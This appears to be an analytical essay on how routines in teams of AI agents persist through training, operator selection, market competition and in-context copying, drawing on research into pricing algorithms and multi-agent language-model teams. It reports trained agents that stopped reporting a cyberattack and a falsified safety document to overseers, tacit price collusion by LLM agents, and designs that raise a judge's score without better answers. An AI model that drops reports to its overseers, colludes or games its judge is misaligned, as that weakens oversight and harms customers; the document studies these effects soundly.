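A filter has to respond to the benefit in question. One that keeps the shortest transcripts, for example, would probably favour agents that skip reviews. Even a filter for team success keeps everything in a successful transcript, including greetings and the contributions of a lazy teammate. Unfiltered copying can also pass on a habit that earlier selection produced. If the transcripts come from a model that learned to ask for reviews because they raised its team's score, that earlier benefit partly explains the new model's habit.

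### Once the weights are frozen

This loop stops when the company stops training and freezes the weights. The agents go on asking for reviews because their weights still make them do so. The faults that reviewers caught during training may explain why the agents have these weights, but any faults caught afterwards cannot change them. If reviews stopped catching faults, the agents would ask for reviews just as often.

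The benefit matters again if the company resumes training. A company that retrains its agents every six months has a slow feedback loop, and between updates the routine depends on what the agents learned earlier. Other loops may still operate during that time, through the agents' notes or managers' decisions about which teams to keep.

### Pricing programs that learn from profits

Much simpler programs provided the classic demonstration that learning from results can produce a collective pattern nobody designed. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two competing firms each used a program to set prices. In every period, both programs chose from the same 15 prices, knowing only what each firm had charged in the previous period. The programs could not communicate, and each learned only from its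 own firm's profits.

The programs used a method called Q-learning. Each kept a table of 3,375 entries, one for each price in each situation, estimating the long-run profit from charging that price. After each period, the program revised the entry it had just used. It chose prices at random at first, then relied more and more on the table. The researchers treated learning as complete when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, and they ran 1,000 such sessions for each combination of settings.

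The programs' profits were between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on the settings, on a scale where 0 is the profit from ordinary competition and 1 is the profit the firms would make as a monopoly. The average was 0.85 in the main experiment. It fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, typically by about 13% when the starting price was 1.78. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. More than 95% of the time, the firm that cut first lost more in the price war than it had gained from the cut. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts, and that these punishments kept prices high.

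This involves two functional claims. The first is that high prices last because they bring profits. During learning, the program's table of estimates provides a feedback loop for this, because a price that brings poor profits gets a lower estimate and the program comes to prefer another. The second is that the price wars exist because they deter price cuts. Later researchers have disputed this second claim.

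Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and then tested them with learning switched off. They confirmed the high prices and the price wars, and a single forced price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But forcing a program to raise its price also usually led its rival to cut prices, as Epivent and Lambin had reported. In 89% of pairs, every combination of prices led back to the same long-run pattern, so prices would have recovered from any disturbance. Even programs with random tables returned to their old prices 70% of the time, compared with 99% for the trained ones.

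Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the best response to each program's fixed strategy. Switching to it would have raised a firm's profits by 17.5% on average. They conclude that prices stay high because the programs never try the strategies that would be more profitable.

These results seriously weaken the claim that the programs had learned to deter one another, but the price wars may still have helped to keep prices high during learning. A program that is still learning experiments mainly by changing its price at random for a single period, and price wars made most such experiments unprofitable. This does not show that the programs retained these responses because of that effect. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso note that, as experimentation declines, the programs hardly ever visit most of the situations in their tables. The entries for those situations may be little more than starting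 values. If so, the price wars had a role function in keeping prices high, but not a proper function.

Both teams also gave new partners to programs that had learned together, and the high prices were resilient to the change only while the programs could still learn. When Calvano and colleagues did this with learning switched on, the profit measure dropped from 0.85 to about 0.2, then rose again as the programs adapted, in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did it with learning switched off. Their measure, which uses prices rather than profits, fell from 0.67 to 0.13, and the frozen programs could not learn to coordinate again.

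Other work suggests that pricing programs can reach high prices in more than one way. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning firms can settle on high prices permanently without any punishment, which it calls "naive collusion". It also cites research in which programs priced competitively once they updated their estimates for prices they had not charged. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested faster-learning programs, which could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods. In 36% of his simulations, punishments made one-period departures unprofitable. Where punishments did not support the high prices, departures typically gained only hundredths of a percent.

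It is uncertain how far these results apply to real markets. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices, and Q-learning programs that experiment enough do not collude. Language models can also set prices through a different process that involves no retraining.

### Training teams of language models

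Researchers have begun to train teams of language models on a shared result. In *JoMoHa* (2026), one model designs the software setup in which a second model attempts a task, and both are trained on whether the attempt succeeds. *TeamGym* (2026) describes a team in which a coordinator must collect information from participants before making a decision. The coordinator and the participants used separate copies of a small model, each with its own weights, and all received the same team payoff. Over 80 updates, their average score on test problems drawn from legal contracts rose from 12% to 22%.

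By the twentieth update, the coordinator was questioning every participant on every test problem, and it was still doing so at the end. Training appears to have kept this habit because it helped the team, but the result comes from a single training run, and the paper states that its measurements of the coordinator's questions are not a causal test.

The most detailed evidence so far concerns peer review. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams in which a "CEO" agent could hire up to eight specialists. All the agents ran on the same model and communicated through a message board. The researchers added up each team's rewards and used the total to adjust the probability of everything its members had written. They did not try to estimate individual contributions.

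After 200 training steps on a wide range of tasks, the average score on 16 benchmarks that the researchers had kept out of training rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The teams had also reorganised themselves:

| | Early in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Teams with at least one peer review | 40% | 67% |
| Hires with a reviewing job title | 13% | 26% |
| Words and word-pieces spent on reviews, per hour | 900 | 2,900 |

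Zarov and colleagues used a language model to identify reviews, which they defined as messages that evaluated a teammate's work and gave a verdict. They found a similar rise in reviews on the benchmarks, so the habit was not limited to the training tasks.

This is close to the coding agents example, with real agents and a known path from the team's score to each agent's behaviour. It does not establish that reviews spread because they improved the results. The training penalised teams for hiring fewer specialists than their budget allowed, and a CEO that has to fill eight places may hire reviewers just to give everyone a job. The time limit also rose from two hours to just over five, which left more time for checking. And because every word received the same credit, reviews could have spread along with something else that helped. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that this method credits words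 that may have had nothing to do with the outcome.

Early on, 40% of teams already used reviews. The model's original training on a great deal of text could explain this, as could the researchers' fine-tuning on 38,374 examples from another language model, since both came before the training on team scores. The team score could therefore explain only the increase in the use of reviews.

Other habits declined. Zarov and colleagues placed the agents in a simulation where other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack. The agents always refused, but the share of runs in which any of them reported the attack to the human evaluators fell from 77% at step 50 to zero by the end. In another scenario, agents could take control away from a human committee. They never did, but they largely stopped raising concerns with an independent inspector.

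The researchers suggest that reporting declined because nothing in the training rewarded it. That would fit the policy gradient, which does not reinforce a habit that never affects the score, even if it benefits people outside the team. But they did not test this explanation, and it is complicated by a third scenario, in which agents could report a falsified safety document to a regulator. The share that did so fell from 68% to below 40%, recovered to 68% by step 190, and ended at 53%.

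## Selection by operators and by markets

A company can change how its agents work without adjusting their weights. It can try several sets of instructions, or several ways of arranging a team, and keep whichever gives the best results. The feedback loop then runs through the operator (whoever runs the agents). Reviews reduce faults, so the company sees a better score and keeps deploying teams that review. Competition can select among companies in a similar way, because customers leave those whose software keeps failing. Neither process requires any agent to notice that reviews help.

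### A search over team designs

A program can do both the trying and the measuring. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMAS*, describe a system that breeds designs for teams of language-model agents. A design is a written specification. It gives each agent its instructions, its underlying model and its tools, and it states which agents pass their work to which others. The program starts with a pool of designs that people had already published, including peer review, debate and majority voting. When a new task arrives, it goes through these steps:

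1. A language model, the designer model, picks several designs from the pool and adapts them to the task.
2. Each design attempts the task, and the program scores it and records what the agents did.
3. The designer model reads the records and writes a new design. It either changes one kind of component in an existing design, such as the instructions or the layout, or combines two designs, taking the layout from one and the other components from both.
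4. The new design attempts the task and gets a score. Steps 3 and 4 repeat a few times.
5. The program uses the design with the highest score and adds it to the pool. It also stores a summary of which changes helped, for use in later tasks.

The score is

R = J − βC

Here J is the mark given by a language model acting as judge, which reads the result and the agents' work but has no answer key. C is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) the agents use, plus 1,000 for every second they take. β sets how heavily C counts against the score. Adding a second reviewer therefore improves a design's score only if it raises J by more than the penalty for the extra tokens and time.

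On BBEH, a benchmark of difficult reasoning problems, the search reached 58.7% accuracy, compared with 46.2% for the best human design. But the search could give each agent a different model, whereas each human design used only one. When Hu and colleagues restricted the search to the model that the best human design had used, it reached 52.8%. So nearly half of the gain seems to have come from mixing models.

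The search also produced features that none of the starting designs had. Some designs included an agent that only checked answers, and used a model that was strong at reasoning for it. A checker that helps with one task can influence later tasks, because the winning design joins the pool and the designer model considers past performance when it chooses from the pool. This is the feedback loop that a functional explanation needs. However, a design wins or loses as a whole, so finding checkers in the winning designs does not prove that the checkers helped.

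The loop between tasks accounts for only part of the system's success. In one comparison, Hu and colleagues carried nothing over between tasks, and the search still beat a single agent by 40.4% to 36.6%. The starting pool of designs mattered more. On a smaller version of BBEH, five rounds of search reached 47.6% when the search started with the human designs and 33.5% when it started with none. Selection can only keep designs that something else has produced, and much of the credit here belongs to the people who wrote the first ones.

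### What a winning design can tell us

Whether an operator keeps a routine depends on where the operator tests it. The results that Hu and colleagues report for peer review, all with the same model (Qwen3-235B), show how much this can matter:

| | Single agent | Peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning problems | 37.8% | 46.2% |
| Workplace tasks | 35.6% | 30.8% |
| Software repairs | 50.2% | 39.4% |

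An operator who tested on the reasoning problems would keep peer review, and one who tested on either of the other sets would drop it. A company might choose peer review because of its results on reasoning problems, then use it for workplace tasks and never test again. It would then be using peer review because of a benefit that appeared in the test but does not occur in workplace tasks.

A search can also keep a design that was merely lucky. Suppose a company tests ten designs on 20 tasks each, and every design has the same 70% chance of solving each task. The designs solve 14 tasks on average, but the best of the ten solves about 17. The features that distinguish the winner, such as a greeting or an extra reviewer, did not cause its higher score. On new tasks, the winner will solve about 14 of every 20.

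Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Design*, guarded against this. Their program tried ten layouts for each kind of task and scored each layout three times on one set of problems. They then measured the winner on a separate set. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, now well out of date, the winners averaged 78.8% over eight kinds of task, compared with 65.3% for a single agent reasoning step by step.

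Their search also illustrates Hempel's point about functional equivalents. For a set of mathematics problems, debate was the best arrangement when the program compared small groups, so the team would have used debate if the search had stopped there. When the program tried larger groups, having more agents work in parallel and taking their most consistent answer did better.

Cadet, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, point out that automated searches discard more than 95% of the designs they test. They kept all 28,568 working designs from 1,701 searches and looked for features that were associated with higher scores on 26 kinds of logic puzzle. They then checked their findings on searches they had set aside.

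Designs in which agents took turns adding to a shared document typically scored 0.135 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than designs without a shared document. Designs that began with agents working separately and one agent then combining their answers scored 0.045 lower than others. Longer instructions were associated with a gain of 0.118, but Cadet and colleagues do not claim that length caused the gain. A design from late in a search might have long instructions because the program has revised it many times, and those revisions might have improved the design in other ways.

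Designs with the shared document had a higher average score than those with separate workers (0.23 against 0.16), but they were less common (20.8% of designs against 44.5%). Perhaps the language model that proposed the designs tended to write designs with separate workers. How often a routine appears among the designs that a search tries may reflect the proposer's tendencies more than the routine's benefits.

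### Breeding and foresight

An operator who picks a team design may seem to be doing what people have always done, which is to choose tools for what they do. Cummins would say that the design, like the upright on the sundial, is there because somebody expected it to work. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa discuss a related proposal by Griffiths that design is a "virtual" form of selection, in which the designer imagines several versions of a thing and mentally discards the ones she thinks would fail.

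Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa reply that a designer's intentions are not enough to settle an artefact's proper function. The inventors of the air-filled bicycle tyre wanted to reduce vibration, but many cyclists cared more about speed, and producers found that they could sell the tyre as a way of going faster. The tyre's speed then helped to explain why people went on making it. They conclude that we should think of design mainly as a source of variation, and look elsewhere for what makes a design last.

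Bred animals are a clearer case of selection by people. A bulldog's flattened face does nothing for its survival. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa say that the face's proper function is to please people, because that is why breeders kept producing dogs with such faces. Even a breeder who knows exactly what she wants cannot produce it directly. She has to wait for the puppies and see which ones people like. The effect of one generation's faces on people therefore helps to explain the faces of the next.

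An automated search combines the two processes. When the designer model in EvoMAS adds a checker after reading that a team has made careless mistakes, it is predicting that the checker will help. That prediction explains why the program tried a checker, but the program kept it because of the score. If checkers regularly lowered the score, the program would select designs without them, however plausible the reasons for adding them.

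In some searches the score is a prediction. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) uses evolutionary search in a simulation to find good combinations of people and AI agents. The program generates a varied set of teams at random, then repeatedly alters existing teams to produce new ones, drawing 80% of the parents from the best teams found so far. This is selection inside the simulation, but a company that adopted the winning team would be relying on a forecast, because no real team's results had influenced the choice. If the simulated reviews helped only because a programmer had assumed that reviews help, that assumption would explain the choice. The real benefit of reviews would become relevant once the company compared the team's actual results with those of an alternative.

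### Selecting on a proxy

Operators can seldom measure exactly what they want, so they measure a proxy for it instead. The judge's mark in EvoMAS is a proxy for correct answers. According to *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025), some searches also use a program that predicts, quickly and with little compute, how well a design would do, which makes it practical to explore far more designs.

When a search keeps a pattern because it raises the score, raising the score is the pattern's proper function. Suppose that adding a reviewer raises the share of correct answers by 5 percentage points and the judge's score by 5 points, while adding a confident summary at the end raises the score by 6 points and has no effect on the answers. If the search can keep only one of them, it keeps the summary. The summary's function is to raise the score, and it performs that function even when the answer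 is wrong.

The company will be disappointed, because it wanted correct answers. That wish explains why the company set up the search, but not why the summary won, since the summary would have won whatever the company wished. Similarly, a bulldog's owner may want a healthy dog, but if breeders chose the dog's ancestors by their faces, the function of its face is not to keep it healthy.

It doesn't follow that a pattern selected on a proxy can only have the function of raising the proxy. If reviews raise the mark by making the answers correct, the causal chain is

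reviews → correct answers → higher mark → reviews kept

and catching errors is part of the explanation. It is then one of the reviews' functions, just as a heart has the function of pumping blood and, by doing so, of supplying the body with oxygen. The alternative is that the judge is impressed by seeing a review, whether or not it changes anything. To find out, the company could show the judge the review comments but throw away the corrections. If the mark rises as much as before, the reviews are there to impress the judge.

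The judge in EvoMAS seems to have been a fairly good proxy. When Hu and colleagues replaced it with the true answers, accuracy rose by 3.4 percentage points on the reasoning problems, 1.5 on the workplace tasks and 3.1 on the software repairs. The designs produced with the judge were therefore almost as good overall, but some of their features could still be there only because the judge favoured them.

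The same problem arises with human judges. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa note that organisations often adopt procedures because they look legitimate, whether or not they are efficient. Looking legitimate helps organisations deal with one another, attract ambitious professionals and win grants. If a manager keeps the coding agents' review routine because the long exchanges of comments look diligent, the routine's function is to reassure the manager.

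### Firms that survive

Managers and search programs compare designs, but economists have argued that competition can select good practices even if nobody compares them. This matters to economics because, as Blume and Easley (2007) observe in *Market Competition and Selection*, most economic models assume that firms maximise profits with full knowledge of their technology and prices, which real firms lack.

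*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) begins by supposing that firms act entirely at random. In its illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads chosen without foresight, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon everyone still travelling is on that road. These travellers were lucky, though an observer might call them wise. If the petrol stations move to another road, the pattern of traffic will change even though no traveller has changed course.

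The same reasoning can explain changes that businesspeople deny making. Suppose wages rise and every owner tells an interviewer that he has not altered his workforce. The firms that happen to use fewer workers per machine now have lower costs than their rivals, so they are more likely to survive. The average number of workers per machine falls even though no firm has changed. Alchian concluded that asking owners how they decide cannot settle whether the economist's theory predicts the outcome.

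Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in a 1953 essay. He argued, in outline, that firms that departed far from profit maximisation would soon go out of business, so economists may treat firms *as if* they maximised profits. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, find an "as if" argument in Alchian too. On their reading, Alchian denied that firms can really maximise profits but held that economists can still model the survivors usefully, because markets "adopt" the firms that best fit their environment.

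Alchian was more cautious than Friedman. He held that a firm survives if it makes some profit, which requires it to be better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners are loafing. He also warned that economists may be assuming too much if they expect firms' behaviour to converge on what would have been best. For a functional explanation, survival in a market can therefore show at most that a practice was better than what rivals were doing, or at least did not ruin the firm.

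Some firms last a long time by luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if they left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would remain after a thousand years. So a firm's survival for a century is weak evidence about its practices unless we know how many firms started.

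### What passes from one year to the next

The economist Sidney Winter objected that Alchian had neglected heredity. Selection can make a practice common only if the firms that profit from it keep using it. A bakery that happens to charge the right price this year may charge the wrong one next year, in which case this year's profits do not help to spread the right pricing. Rivals also cannot easily learn a successful policy from a firm that does not know it has one. Winter also pointed out that selection is weak where competition is weak, since a firm with no serious rivals can keep wasteful practices as long as it covers its costs.

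In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Winter proposed that routines play the role in economic change that genes play in biological evolution. A routine is a firm's regular way of doing something, such as setting prices, hiring staff or deciding what to research. Firms with profitable routines expand, so those routines come to govern a larger share of the industry. Firms whose profits fall too low search for new routines. The theory thus combines selection among firms with something close to Van Parijs's threshold version of reinforcement inside each firm.

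Nelson and Winter stressed that much of a human firm's routine depends on skills that its staff cannot write down, so even the firm itself has trouble copying it. A routine used by a team of agents may be easier to copy. If the review routine is in the team's written instructions, a growing company can give exactly the same routine to a thousand new teams. Winter's objection is stronger if the routine exists only in habits that one team has developed from its own notes and messages.

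### Profitable firms and productive firms

Even where selection works well, it favours profitable firms, and a firm can be profitable without being efficient. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries in which they could observe each producer's prices separately from the quantities it made. Most earlier research lacked this information and measured productivity by revenue.

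For example, suppose one bakery makes 125 loaves for each hour of work and sells them at 80 cents, while another makes 100 and sells them at a dollar. Both take in $100 an hour, so they look equally productive by revenue alone, although the first is 25% more efficient. A third bakery makes only 80 loaves an hour, but customers like its bread enough to pay $1.50, so it takes in $120. If all three have the same costs, the least efficient bakery is the most likely to survive.

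Foster and colleagues found that physical productivity tends to go with lower prices, while productivity measured by revenue goes with higher ones. Earlier studies had therefore failed to separate the effects of efficiency and demand on firms' survival, and had understated both. Markets select for efficiency and also for whatever lets a firm charge more.

A review routine can spread through a market for reasons other than preventing faults. Customers might pay more for reviewed software, even if the review finds nothing. Or the routine might belong to a company with a famous name or a good sales department, and spread as the company grew. In the first case, the routine's function would be to reassure customers. In the second, it would have no function arising from market selection, because the company would have grown as fast without it.

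### How long a market takes

Market selection is often slow. Suppose that companies with the review routine have 10% of the market, and that their business grows 5% faster each quarter than everyone else's. The ratio of their share to the rest of the market starts at 10 to 90, or 1/9, and is multiplied by 1.05 each quarter. They reach half the market when the ratio is 1, so the number of quarters is

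log 9 / log 1.05 ≈ 45

or just over eleven years. In the first six months, their share rises only from 10% to 10.9%. To reach half the market in that time, their business would have to triple each quarter relative to their rivals'.

If companies replace their agent systems every few months, a benefit of this size explains very little about which routines are common. Almost all of the 10% would be due to whatever made companies adopt reviews in the first place. If a company switches to a new model but keeps the old written instructions, the routine survives and its advantage can continue to accumulate. But the new model could also make the routine a handicap while it is still slowly becoming more common. In the results for peer review on software repairs, reviews raised accuracy by 2 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and lowered it by about 11 with Qwen3-235B.

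Frequent change also makes it harder for a single company to learn by trial and error. Alchian pointed out that a firm can tell whether an action helped only by comparing the result with what would have happened otherwise. If the company introduces reviews in the same month as a new model, and faults fall, it cannot tell which was responsible. Even in a stable environment, a firm that makes only small improvements may get stuck. Alchian compared it to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but might have to come down to reach the top of the mound.

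### Copying successful rivals

The practices of successful firms can spread by imitation, even if their competitors do not go bankrupt. Alchian thought that uncertainty gives firms a strong motive to imitate whatever successful firms have in common, and that many conventional business practices, such as standard mark-ups, began this way. Imitators also make mistakes, and occasionally a mistake is an improvement that others copy.

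Copying can be much faster than growth. Suppose that every company compares itself with one randomly chosen rival each quarter, and that whichever did worse adopts the other's practice. If companies with reviews come out ahead in 55% of comparisons with companies that lack them, then 55% of those meetings favour reviews and 45% favour doing without, a net advantage of 10%. The table gives the time it takes for reviews to go from 10% to 50% of companies, alongside the figure for growth alone, which refers to shares of the market:

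| How the routine spreads | Quarters |
|---|---|
| Its users grow 5% faster | 45 |
| Copying, if its users come out ahead 55% of the time | 22 |
| Copying, if its users come out ahead 75% of the time | 5 |

If the companies compared themselves every week, the same numbers would be in weeks rather than quarters. But weekly results are noisier than quarterly ones, so reviews would probably win a smaller majority of the comparisons.

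Copying therefore helps most when results arrive quickly and the advantage is large enough to notice. The routine must also be visible from outside. Rivals can observe a competitor's prices, but they may never learn how its agents check one another's work unless the company publishes its methods or an employee takes them to a new job. Rivals also have to copy the part that mattered. They might instead adopt the successful company's model, its job titles for agents or the tone of its messages, as Boyd and Richerson's villagers might copy their neighbours' hats.

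Publication makes designs easier to copy and affects what companies select for. The first designs in the EvoMAS pool all came from published research, so a design could reach the pool without having survived in any market. Researchers often publish a design because it did well on a benchmark. If companies adopt it for that reason, its benchmark scores explain its spread, and its effect on customers may have played no part.

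Companies can also copy one another without regard to results. If each company copies the largest firm in the industry, the share using reviews could rise from 10% to 50% within a year even if reviews never catch a fault. Their rapid spread would look like evidence of a large benefit.

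## Adaptation during a run, without retraining

Agents in a single team can also copy one another within minutes, without any change to their weights. A language model receives its instructions, earlier messages and test results as one long text, called its context, and what it writes depends on all of it. When a coding agent asks for a review, the request becomes part of its teammates' context. A routine can therefore last through a run, from when the company starts the agents until it shuts them down, even if nobody retrains or replaces them.

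### Three ways to keep a routine going

Suppose the company finds from the team's log that most changes over the past month went through review. At least three processes could have caused this.

One feedback mechanism is reinforcement, in which agents repeat what worked. An agent reads that reviewed changes passed their tests and unreviewed ones failed, and becomes more likely to ask for a review, even if it doesn't know why reviews help. If reviews stopped catching faults, the routine would fade as new results replaced the old ones in the context. It would also fade if fault reports started going to another department, because the agents could no longer see the results, even though reviews would be as useful as before.

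When agents follow precedent, they copy what is common. Language models tend to continue a text in the way it has been going, so a log full of review requests leads to more of them, whether or not the reviews catch anything. Deleting the old requests would end the routine. A busy week in which agents skipped most reviews might also end it, since skipping would then be the common practice.

Precedent can last a long time. Suppose the team makes 50 changes a week, and the chance that an agent asks for a review of a change equals the share of last week's changes that were reviewed. If that share starts at half, it varies randomly from week to week until the team reviews every change or none. This takes about 69 weeks on average, and the two outcomes are equally likely.

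The third process is intention, in which an agent works out that reviews would prevent faults and asks for them for that reason. It could do this before any review had taken place, by imagining the alternatives and rejecting the worse ones (Griffiths's "virtual" selection). If the agents read a message that automatic tests now catch every fault, they could stop reviewing at once, even if the message were false. Without such a message, they might keep reviewing long after reviews had stopped preventing faults.

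Only reinforcement is the hidden loop that Elster and his critics argued about, but it can occur together with intention. An agent that writes, "Reviewed changes needed fewer repairs, so keep reviewing," is learning from a real benefit and acting on an expected one, as the fisherman did with his knot.

### Do models learn from rewards in their context?

Reinforcement during a run is possible only if models respond to the good and bad results they read about. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning, and they disagree about how much of it happens.

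*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 on 100 puzzles in which the player has to make 24 from four numbers. The model tried each puzzle 50 times. Before each attempt, it saw its earlier attempts, with every step scored from 0 to 3. The same model had assigned these scores by estimating whether 24 was still reachable. It solved 90% of the puzzles at least once, compared with 49% when it tried repeatedly without seeing its earlier attempts. It also did worse when the researchers set every score to zero or showed it only the last three attempts.

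Setting the scores to zero is an imperfect test, because a zero signals to the model that 24 is now impossible, which is often false. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh et al., 2026) used better controls. Models saw their own earlier attempts at programming problems and simulated science experiments, but with the scores reversed, replaced with random ones or left out. Qwen-3.5-9B, a small model, did better with earlier attempts in its context than without them, but the attempts helped about as much with random scores or no scores as with true ones. Reversing the scores made only a small difference.

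They then gave six models fixed sets of earlier attempts at programming problems, with true, random or reversed scores. In 213 of the 360 combinations of model and problem, the attempts did not help. In 133 they helped, but random or reversed scores did at least as well as true ones. True scores did best in only 14. That figure probably understates the effect of the scores, because ties counted against true scores. If the scores made no difference and there were no ties, true scores would have done best by chance in at least a third (about 49) of the 147 cases where the attempts helped.

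Kwon and colleagues also measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B wrote the same program again after seeing it in a list of ten:

| | Worst program in the list | Best program in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Model sees no earlier programs | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Model sees the programs without scores | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Model sees the programs with true scores | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Same, but with this program's score reversed | 3.0% | 1.6% |

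Showing the model a bad program made it more than four times as likely to write that program again, and a low score removed only a quarter of that increase. For the best program, exposure alone added 0.7 percentage points and the score added 1.2. But moving the best program to the end of the list raised the rate at which the model wrote it from 3.0% to 13.2%, a much larger change than any score produced.

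The two teams' results may differ partly because they used different models and scoring. Kwon and colleagues did not test models with more than 100 billion weights, and for programming problems they gave one score per attempt rather than one per step. Song and colleagues also had a model guess the abstracts of scientific papers published after its training ended, and scored each guess. The model kept improving over 200 rounds, while other methods soon stopped improving. This is better evidence of learning from scores than the number puzzles are, because the model could not have memorised the answers.

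So reinforcement within a context seems possible but weak, at least in smaller models, and precedent often has a stronger effect. If the coding agents read a plain log of past work, they may copy failed changes along with successful ones.

### Agreeing on a letter

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how a group of agents can settle on a convention. They used 24 agents, all running on the same model. In each game, two randomly selected agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent saw only its own last five games, including its partners' letters and the points it had won or lost. The instructions did not mention a larger group. Yet with three of the four models, the whole population used one letter by round 15, and populations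 of 200 also reached agreement.

A shared letter benefits everyone because everyone wins points. A simpler version of the game, with two letters, Q and M, and played by Llama 3.1, tested whether the points kept agents using the shared letter. Agents that matched in their first game kept their letter 99.4% of the time, while agents that failed to match switched 97.3% of the time.

Both reinforcement and precedent would produce these figures. An agent that always copies its last partner's letter would keep its own letter after a match and switch after a mismatch. Intention would also fit, since the instructions told agents to think step by step and to maximise their points given what the other player does. To separate these processes, someone would have to leave the letters visible and remove or scramble the points. Points may be unnecessary, since Ashery and colleagues cite other experiments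 in which language models reached consensus without any incentive, although only in groups of limited size.

Another of their results is hard to explain by reinforcement alone. In some populations, every agent started with a memory of five successful games played with the same letter. When that letter was Q, the Llama 3.1 agents abandoned it for M without outside pressure, although Q had won points in every remembered game. In other populations, the researchers added agents that always used the rival letter. The share needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. But in every game against one of these agents, the other player saw the rival letter and also lost 50 points, so this test could not separate the effect of precedent from that of reinforcement either.

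The preference for M developed during play. Agents chose it 50.8% of the time in their first game, which is indistinguishable from chance, and 56.3% by their third. As Hempel's objection would suggest, the points could explain at most why a population settles on *some* letter, while the choice of letter depends on the model's quirks and the early games.

Critics have also suggested that the models might have read about such games in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) addresses this objection. Having read about the games could explain why agents switch after a mismatch, but it would not fully explain their choice of letter, which varied from one run to another.

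### Setting prices from a record of profits

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models in the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. The main experiment still uses GPT-4 in the latest version of the paper, from August 2026. Two agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, along with "plans and insights" it had written for itself. The agents could not communicate and were not told how demand depended on price.

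The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One stressed long-run profit, and the other pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level of 1.47. Over the last 50 periods, prices averaged 1.69 under the undercutting instructions and were higher under the profit instructions. A monopolist would have charged 1.92. When the researchers repeated the profit version with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, prices averaged 1.79.

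The best evidence that profits guided the agents comes from a preliminary test with a single firm. GPT-4 settled close to the most profitable price in all three runs. It did not know the demand, so it must have used its record of sales and profits.

With two firms, the evidence is weaker. Some pairs of agents charged more than the monopoly price, although both would have earned more by charging less. In another test, one firm had the instructions that stressed profit and the other had those that mentioned undercutting. The firm with the undercutting instructions charged less and earned more, but the other was still charging higher prices at the end. If profits had controlled prices closely, we would expect the pairs above the monopoly price to have cut their prices, and perhaps the firm that earned less to have done the same.

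Fish and colleagues showed that the agents' notes affected their prices. They rewound each run to an early period, erased an agent's insights and replaced its plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price was 0.039 higher on average than in the original run. When they inserted a sentence about undercutting instead, the price was 0.038 lower. The agent had the same record of profits and no insights in both cases, so the inserted sentences must account for the difference.

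This supports attributing intention to the agents, since they acted on a written expectation about what would happen if they cut prices. But 0.039 is small compared with the 0.22 gap between the competitive price and 1.69, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war. The agents also tended to follow each other's prices. Under the instructions that stressed profit, if one firm's price was 1.00 higher in one period, its rival's was about 0.10 higher in the next. This pattern is consistent with either punishing price cuts or merely copying the rival's price.

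In the main experiment, agents always saw their true profits. The experiment therefore shows that high prices were profitable and that notes helped keep prices high, but not that the profits helped keep them high. Showing that would have required changing the profits that agents saw while keeping everything else the same.

### Coordinating without seeing one another

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) used a task that is hard for agents to solve if they all do the same thing. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the total has to match a hidden target. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They do not see one another's numbers or know how many agents there are. If every agent lowers its number by 1, the total falls by 10, so agents that respond alike can keep overshooting in both directions.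 They do better if some adjust more than others.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts:

- The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range.
- The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music.
- The third prompt included a persona and also told agents to think about what others might guess and to adjust their own guesses to complement the group.

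To measure coordination, Riedl used *synergy*, the information that two agents' guesses provide together but neither provides alone. Let X₁ and X₂ be two agents' guesses in one round, and T their guesses in the next. The information that X₁ and X₂ give about T divides into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; T) = U₁ + U₂ + R + S

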